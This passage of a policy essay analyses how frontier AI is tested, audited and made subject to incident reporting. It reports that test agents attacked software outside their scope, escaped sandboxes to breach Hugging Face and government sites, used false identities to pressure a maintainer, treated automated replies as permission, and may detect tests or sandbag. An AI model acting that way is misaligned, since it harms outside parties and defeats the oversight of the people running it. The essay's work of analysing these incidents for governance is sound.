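or about 5 percent. So a tester who sees 0 of 10 can rule out true rates above roughly 26 percent with 95 percent confidence, but can't rule out lower ones. The same sum is alarming from the attacker's side. Someone who makes ten independent attempts with that model has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

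To bring the limit down to 1 percent, a tester would need about 300 attempts, all of them failures. At Zero Energy's median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 if failures cost as much as successes. A government can easily afford that for one range, but probably not for every task and every new version of a model.

Counting the steps completed also gives more information per run than recording only whether the model finished. A small sample is enough when the results are extreme. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in 12 of 12 attempts only about one time in twenty, so there is little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at Zero Energy in the form AISI built it.

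### GPT-6 Astra and the attacks nobody requested

The network tests measured what models could do on request. In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether agents given a security task in a simulation would, without being asked, attack software outside the task's scope. AISI looked mainly for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that others rely on. The test used no live systems, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

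GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

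Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't from a human.

OpenAI's own tests were much more reassuring. OpenAI wrote in the system card that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

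Both findings may be right, because Astra could behave better than the older models in typical use but worse in rare situations. Ordinary coding work rarely gives a model a reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI drew on incidents in which earlier models had misbehaved. Skill may also explain part of the difference, because a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. But skill can't explain all of it, since AISI found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

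Rare situations matter more for catastrophic risk, so AISI's result deserves more weight here than the average over 54,000 routine tasks. It is also a good argument for outside testing, because the developer's own results showed only an improvement.

### Should a test decide whether a model is released?

The argument for making release depend on a test is that even an imperfect test is better than letting the developer decide alone. Before release, a developer can still hold a model back, add safeguards or limit who gets it, but it can't recall the weights once they are public. Regulators already require trials before a company can sell a drug, even though those trials also miss rare side effects.

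Testing a model differs from testing a drug because a model may notice signs of a test and change its behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task ("sandbagging"). It might also behave worse if it concludes that the people it would harm are fictional.

AISI called simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra result, and OpenAI says evaluation awareness limits what its own alignment tests can show. In April 2026 AISI described an agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed test environments) that had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. AISI had taken initial countermeasures against this.

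Testers can check a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognized the test, but the cheating results show that they can't rely on the absence of such signs. OpenAI has also stressed the need for methods beyond reading the reasoning. More realistic tests help too, but they carry risks of their own.

Results also depend heavily on the setup. Low token limits made models look weaker than they were, while Zero Energy's configuration mistake made the task easier. If an official pass mark had been based on these tests, a developer and a regulator could have argued for months about which errors mattered.

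Test tasks can also become too easy. The longest task in AISI's timed cyber suite would take a human expert 12 hours, and without the 2.5-million-token limit the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. A release rule can still use these results, because a model that solves every task has shown that it is over any threshold the tasks were designed to detect. But they cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold higher than the hardest task. OpenAI's Critical level, for example, refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and testing on a single simulated network cannot show whether a model could break into those.

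A short testing window makes these problems worse. GPT-6 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took less than two days, so 30 days is enough to run an existing test many times, but not to build a new one when the old ones prove too easy or to complete most laboratory trials of a model's help with biological tasks. Results can also reach the public too late. AISI tested Astra before its release but published the supply-chain result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI had begun the rollout. It published the Zero Energy result two weeks after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said it had released that model with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested.

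Some risks appear only once a model is in use. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand how the system worked, but CAISI tried to break into the product after its release. The problem is greater for open-weight models, because users can retrain them. In October 2026 AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but one that might not survive further training by a user.

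These objections show that a test cannot prove a model safe, but they are much weaker against a rule that a bad result should delay release until the developer has better safeguards. Testers learn something important when a model breaks into a well-defended network in twelve out of twelve attempts, even if the setup is flawed, but they learn rather little when it fails ten times. A sensible rule would therefore treat a dangerous result as a reason to act and let the developer proceed with monitoring after a clean one.

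Even the more modest rule would have drawbacks. As NCSC warns, success in a simulation may not carry over to real networks, and withholding a model that is good at finding flaws also deprives defenders of it. The rule could also undermine voluntary testing. Developers currently give AISI and CAISI unfiltered versions of their models partly because the results have no automatic consequences. If a bad result could cost a company months of revenue, the company would have reason to offer less access, or none. A government that wants tests to affect release probably also needs the legal power to obtain the model.

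### When the tests themselves did harm

Developers learn more about a model from realistic tests, but in 2026 several such tests affected real people and organisations. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents that had broken out of an internal test attacked Hugging Face in July. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own cyber tests. This was possible because a configuration mistake had left a testing environment run by another company connected to the open internet.

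AISI's own incident was different because AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

AISI ran 122 attempts with seven models on two ranges. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, though a few had limited effects, and it acknowledged that several came close to causing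 harm.

The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The usual confidence intervals would therefore be too narrow, and the result doesn't show that Mythos 5 misbehaves a fifth of the time in general.

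Unclear instructions were part of the cause. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't attack, but, as OpenAI points out, it didn't explain what they could do with the internet connection. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, and Astra's occasional attacks in the September simulation came after AISI had spelled out the limits. Clearer instructions help, but testers can't rely on them to contain an agent.

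AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), leaves open how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the model thought it was all a game, the incident is weaker evidence of bad intentions but just as strong a reason for containment, because the maintainer was a real person either way.

AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It ran Zero Energy offline, with separate monitoring. The Astra models still solved it by building the tools they needed, so in that test at least, being offline did not hide what they could do.

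## Independent audit of developers

A simulated attack shows how a model behaves, but only an audit of the company can show whether the developer installed the safeguards it promised and reported its own tests honestly. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, while California and New York still leave them up to developers.

### Tests, audits and embedded evaluators

People in this debate use "evaluator" and "auditor" almost interchangeably, although the work can be very different. Take a company whose framework promises filters against biological misuse once a model passes a certain threshold:

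- An outside test of the model tries to get past the filters. It shows how well they worked on the version the testers received.
- An audit of the company checks whether it kept its promise. The auditor reads records and interviews staff to learn when the company ran its biology tests, whether the filters were in place at release, and who approved any exceptions.
- An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months and might notice that engineers plan to weaken the filters next week.

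A model can be dangerous even if its developer's paperwork is perfect, and only a test would reveal the danger. But even when the model is harmless, the developer may have ignored half its framework, which matters because its next model may be dangerous.

Audits also differ in how much confidence they justify. Accountants distinguish "reasonable assurance", where the auditor has enough evidence to say the accounts are right, from "limited assurance", where the auditor says only that they found nothing to suggest the accounts were wrong. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier developers, proposed a similar scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Its four levels run from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommended the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second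 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### How compulsory checks left the bills and came back

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether they followed their own safety protocol. The auditor could have seen any material reasonably necessary for the job, and the attorney general would have received the results, according to *SB 813* (2026), a July bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California legislators removed the clause before passing the bill, and they also removed audit clauses from bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care. New York legislators removed a similar clause from the RAISE Act.

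In a letter opposing AB 1405, the bill to register auditors, trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no settled standards for audits or for auditors' conduct. In its analysis, the committee concluded that legislators mainly lacked a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards, rather than interest in audits. This reading is generous, because the groups were opposing a bill that would have started to build such a framework, and TechNet then opposed SB 813, which was meant to produce the standards.

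European negotiators kept a requirement for outside evaluation, but it covers models rather than the companies that develop them. According to CSIS, companies that sign the Code of Practice must have outsiders evaluate their models unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company can't find adequate experts. Industry objected that even this went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Qualified evaluators are still scarce, so companies may often be able to claim the second exception.

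Illinois legislators went further with SB 315. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law. The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommended improvements;
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority;
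- the audit's method, the people who carried it out, and their conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor must sign the report. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see it, and the developer must publish a high-level summary.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. One reason may be that a company with few commitments in its own framework has to do fairly little to pass a compliance audit. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have to develop some themselves.

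The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 federal discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year. The auditor would judge whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it.

### California's rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026 (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Neither law requires developers to be audited.

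From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or conducts AI compliance audits in California to register. It covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state AI law, so it probably doesn't apply to someone who only tests what a model can do. Governor Newsom has ordered the state's Government Operations Agency to complete the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

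Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not review their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible for the matter under audit at the company being audited. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. According to CalMatters Digital Democracy, members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

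SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation (IVO). To qualify, auditors must show the agency that they know how to assess AI risks and choose methods and measures for doing so. Once accepted, they must report every year on their methods, governance and any funding that bears on their independence. The agency must publish the criteria by 1 May 2027.

In the July version of SB 813, a seven-member commission would have set the standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise for fields as different as healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. The final law instead has the Government Operations Agency convene working groups to identify standards, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author.

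A company's main legal reason to volunteer for an audit under SB 813 is that, if someone sues it over harm from its model, having been audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But an unfavourable report could also help the person suing, so companies that expect one have good reason not to volunteer, and the scheme will tend to attract those that least need an audit.

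### What the November report would add

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommendations released by California Governor Newsom on 18 November, would require outside verification against state standards during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into test procedures, continually assess the models with sufficient access to them, and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

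The last of these would be a substantial change, since SB 53 doesn't make companies send the state unredacted versions of what they publish.

The state could also revoke the licence of a verifier that wasn't independent or competent enough. According to CalMatters, the panel that advised on the report asked California to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting companies hire their own. The panel would also put a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. This surcharge seems strange, because it would add more to the price of a thorough audit than a superficial one.

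| Rule or proposal | Compulsory? | What the outsider judges | Who picks the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with exceptions | The model | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the law | Developer |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | Compliance with state law; for IVOs, also the risks of the model | Developer |
| California's November report | Yes, continuing | Compliance with state standards | Possibly the state |
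| Federal draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate | Developer, from licensed auditors |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Yes, regularly | The developer's risk report | Developer, possibly with pooled funding |

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that AVERI urged Newsom to act on the recommendations by calling a special session or using his existing powers, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January.

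### Testing the argument for compulsory audits

The argument for compulsory audits can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A company should not be the only judge of its own safety.
2. There are auditors competent to judge it.
3. Those auditors can see enough to do so.
4. They will report what they find, even about a company that pays them.

Conclusion: compulsory audits will give governments and the public reliable information that they can't get from the companies' own reports.

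Hardly anyone now defends relying entirely on developers' self-assessment. Dario Amodei called in June for compulsory testing by qualified third parties. Rob Reich, one of California's advisers, complained that there is "more oversight of the cafeteria offering sandwiches to employees" at a developer than of its models. The better evidence for outside checks is that AISI found a problem in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own tests hadn't shown. But AISI is a government body, so its finding doesn't show that private auditors would do as well.

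The premise that auditors are competent is probably the weakest at present. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn that a proper evaluation needs experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and should also cover the incentives inside the company. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes their guidelines. Only a few bodies outside the companies, such as METR, Irregular and the two government institutes, have much experience with unreleased frontier models.

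The shortage of auditors is less serious for some parts of an audit than for others. An accountancy firm can check whether a company ran its tests on time and recorded who approved the release. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements. But an accountancy firm probably couldn't tell whether a biology test was any good. Illinois may therefore find enough auditors for its compliance audits by 2028, but California's proposed verifiers would have to design tests, so they will be much harder to find.

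Few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy, so the profession is unlikely to mature before the law requires audits. A law requiring them from a fixed date a year or two away is a sensible compromise, provided that somebody checks the quality of the first audits.

METR could work out how close Anthropic was to its own threshold for automated research only because METR had seen the unredacted risk report. But METR still relied on Anthropic's own numbers. To check them, an auditor needs the underlying logs and people to question.

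Anthropic's June proposal would give evaluators the unredacted risk report and system cards, its most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. More than 200 researchers and evaluators went further in a September letter, asking that several evaluation groups have the same access as a company's own safety staff. Illinois auditors will get everything "reasonably necessary" to do their work, but lawyers on each side will interpret that phrase differently.

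**Independence.** Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, according to CalMatters. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from other evaluators and asks what they leave unsaid to protect their access. Even without lying, an auditor can phrase a finding more gently or leave out a doubtful one.

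Finance has two discouraging precedents. Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting and other services than for auditing the company, and it approved accounts that hid large debts. In response, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors. Before the 2008 crash, bond sellers could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat this mistake. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

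There is good evidence that changing who hires and pays an auditor changes what the auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid its own environmental auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less.

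The experiment is encouraging for California's idea of assigning auditors, but a judgement that a model is unlikely to have hidden abilities is far harder to recheck than a chimney's emissions, which an inspector can measure again to catch an auditor who lied. Assigning auditors also does little good when only two or three bodies can do the work.

Mandatory audits should themselves reduce the soft pressure on auditors. Currently, a laboratory that dislikes an evaluator can stop working with it and hire nobody. A laboratory that needed an audit every year and had few auditors to choose from would be less able to punish a frank one. This advantage would fade as more firms entered the market and laboratories had more choice, which is when assigning auditors to laboratories would become most useful.

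### Cost, secrecy and unfinished standards

TechNet's complaint about cost is mostly that companies would have to duplicate work. Ohio and Connecticut have been working on their own schemes for verifying AI, and a company might have to satisfy several conflicting sets of "best practices." California's SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to accept audits done for substantially similar requirements. The price of a single audit is a weak objection for companies with over $500 million in revenue, the only ones that Illinois will require to have one. It would be a stronger objection if legislators extended audits to small developers.

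Protecting developers' secrets is a more serious problem, because an auditor who knows how a laboratory trains and protects its models is an attractive target for spies. Trade groups want auditors to have a duty of confidentiality, and Anthropic would forbid evaluators to copy, keep or disclose confidential information, while leaving them generally free to publish their concerns. AB 1405, however, requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Regulators need those records to investigate a bad audit, so the better solution is probably to hold the most sensitive ones on the developer's premises under the auditor's control. The law may need clarifying to allow that.

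The Chamber of Commerce also called AB 1405 "premature" at a committee hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, warning that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality and breed distrust. A supporter replied that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements. That is true, but accountants took decades to develop their standards, and an audited balance sheet is much easier to define than an acceptable risk of catastrophe. The Chamber's warning is a good argument against giving companies legal credit for audits before the standards exist, which SB 813 does to some extent.

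O'Shaughnessy objects that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements prevent companies from testing for show. Both could be right about different laws. A company can easily treat a question such as "did you follow your framework?" as a formality. That is harder if, as Anthropic proposes, the evaluator must publish whether it disagrees with the company's overall assessment of each risk.

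### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting third-party evaluators embedded in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator can watch decisions as staff make them, including decisions about models the company uses internally and may never release, while a yearly auditor mostly reconstructs what has already happened. That would be valuable because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a review of the paperwork months later would have come too late to stop them.

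Governments took up the idea within days. In his executive order of 18 September, Newsom asked whether California should require frontier companies to host an IVO in their laboratories for regular audits, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Such an arrangement would fit the November report's call for continuing assessment, although a verifier with good remote access might also satisfy it. External auditing under the White House Accord is voluntary.

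For now, embedding evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI depends on the companies' own promises. The companies can decide who chooses the evaluators, which meetings and systems the evaluators can enter, and whether they can publish without permission. The value of embedding depends on these details. Evaluators who work beside the same engineers every day may also come to see problems the way the engineers do.

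American bank supervisors have long faced that difficulty with the examiners they station inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the government, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't send them away, as an AI company can with auditors it has invited in.

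## Incident reporting

An evaluator inside a company might see a model break out of a test as it happens, but a government usually finds out only if someone reports it. California and the EU already require developers to report certain incidents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. But the two American laws mostly require reports only after someone is hurt, so they would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face or the two other 2026 cases described below.

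### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
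- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside any test designed to provoke that behaviour.

Some clauses in SB 53's definition of a reportable incident require bodily injury. One injured person is enough to meet that requirement, far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries for a catastrophic risk. But the clauses don't apply when nobody is hurt, so if a foreign government copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 wouldn't require a report until the theft had injured someone.

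According to *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opposition by narrowing earlier drafts, limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". The law gives developers 24 hours to alert an authority when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a model that has escaped control and is about to hurt someone isn't yet a critical safety incident unless it also deceived its developer. This rule therefore doesn't require the developer to report it, though any sensible company would call the police anyway.

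The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, uses the same four definitions.

The EU's term is "serious incident". Under the AI Act, this is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
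- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 sets a separate reporting rule for high-risk AI systems (European Commission draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*, 2025).

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "near miss" to mean an event that could have caused harm but didn't. It found that, as of July 2025, there was no agreed definition even of an AI "incident". The two state laws and the EU rules don't require developers to report near misses as such, but the American clause on deception covers some of them because it applies even when no harm occurs.

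### Deadlines and when they start

| Rule | Reportable event | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that one has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | DIGIT |
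| Both states | Critical safety incident posing imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
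| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same | Same |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so a California developer could argue that it hadn't discovered an incident until its lawyers had decided that the event qualified. New York mostly avoids this problem because its deadline starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. Congress used a similar test in its 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies, which, like New York's law, allows 72 hours. New York requires smaller frontier developers to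 report incidents too, but its fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

In Europe, reasonable suspicion that a model caused harm is enough to require a report, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). But the developer must first know that its model was involved, and finding out can take time when the victim is another company and the attacker is one of thousands of agents in a test.

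The reports also differ in content. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to explain the cause or say what it has fixed. Under the EU Code, companies send updates every four weeks while the problem continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. European officials should therefore learn much more about an incident, if it counts as serious.

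### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

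If the breach had been reportable under all three sets of rules and New York's law had already been in force, reports would have been due, counting from 20 July, by 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU Code and 4 August in California.

California officials said the incident fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but there was no sign that anyone had been injured or that the damage came near $1 billion.

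Whether the clause on deception applied is harder to judge. METR's brief independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack. The evaluation was meant to test hacking, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably didn't apply. But the clause required OpenAI to report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacking a real company together looks like decent evidence of higher risk. It is less clear that they deceived OpenAI, since agents can break rules without hiding it from the people who set them.

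OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the breach. It had signed the Code of Practice, which sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so it probably had a stronger reason to report in Europe than in California. In October, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argued that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but warned that future incidents might not be.

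Their first conclusion is open to dispute because the Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. It covers disruption of critical infrastructure only if the disruption is irreversible, and Hugging Face probably isn't critical infrastructure. The best arguments for a duty to report are that the attack seriously harmed Hugging Face's property or exposed personal data that EU law protects. The Code's five-day deadline suggests that its drafters expected some breaches to qualify, but a voluntary code can't widen the Act's definition. The definition also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to developers of models, which is another ground for dispute.

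The warning about future incidents is more convincing. If the same agents had broken into a server that held no personal data and left it undamaged, OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report, even though the failure inside OpenAI would have been the same.

#### What the investigations could establish

OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports on 26 August. METR looked at how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, and concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. The finding is useful to other developers, who run similar tests with similar scoring.

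GovAI says the investigations produced concrete lessons but were limited and voluntary, and left important questions unanswered. The law didn't require OpenAI to let outsiders investigate, so they could see only what the company chose to share. An accident investigator with legal powers could have demanded emails and interviews to find out who had approved the test's isolation and whether staff had raised concerns beforehand.

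### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents had also gained access to an Australian government health website on 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The affected systems included a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and told the Australian government in September.

Suppose OpenAI gave notice on 1 September. It would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it had discovered the intrusion on or after 17 August. The earliest discovery date would have been 27 August under the EU Code's five-day deadline and 29 August under New York's 72-hour deadline. These deadlines would apply only if the intrusion was reportable, which it almost certainly wasn't in California or New York, because there is no sign that anyone was hurt.

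A shorter deadline would have reduced only part of the delay. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the access, and under all three sets of rules the reporting period would not have begun before then. Discovery was also slow when an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police were told in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). In both cases, requiring developers to check their agents' outside activity promptly might have saved more time than shortening the reporting deadline.

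The Australian government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. On 10 November it released 18 recommendations from a rapid review across several agencies, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, includes these among them:

- consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents;
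- explore protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities;
- consider changing the criminal law for cases of serious misconduct.

The government accepted the recommendations and says it has begun work on them, alongside plans for a new regulator. Many of its commitments are only to consider or explore measures, and it hasn't yet said how quickly companies would have to report. But "misaligned behaviour" describes what a model did, regardless of the harm that followed, so a law written in those terms could cover the Medicare case, which SB 53 almost certainly doesn't.

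### Twenty visa applications and the federal response

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer dates the applications to May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the case to the government.

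The incident did little harm, and neither state law would have required a report. But a model that uses a real government website in place of a broken test page could do a lot of damage if the form there moves money or cancels someone's benefits.

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. The demand appears to rest on political pressure, since Congress has passed no law requiring such reports. According to Hoefer, the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to work out how laboratories should report breaches, hacks and similar events to the federal government.

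The next day the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Their document defines a "super intelligence control incident" as an agent taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

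In a control incident, the AI system itself is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident someone attacks a computer system. The agencies therefore exclude cases in which an outsider's instructions were the primary cause, such as a prompt injection, where an attacker hides commands in material the agent reads. One event can still be both kinds of incident, as the agents' attack on Hugging Face was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

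The federal definition fits the 2026 cases much better than the state laws do. The Hugging Face case clearly qualifies, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident too. The definition's weakness is the word "significant", which lets a company dismiss a small but revealing event as trivial.

The agencies also recommend, but do not require, that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before they restart a system. These steps would help shorten the long delays before incidents are discovered, and they go well beyond what US states require in an incident report.

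State law could give federal guidance more force. Under SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, California's emergency office may let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document if the federal reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses this option but fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. New York has the same option but would still require copies of the reports. The October practices probably don't qualify yet because they lack the firm deadline that an equivalent to California's rule would need.

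### GovAI's seven recommendations

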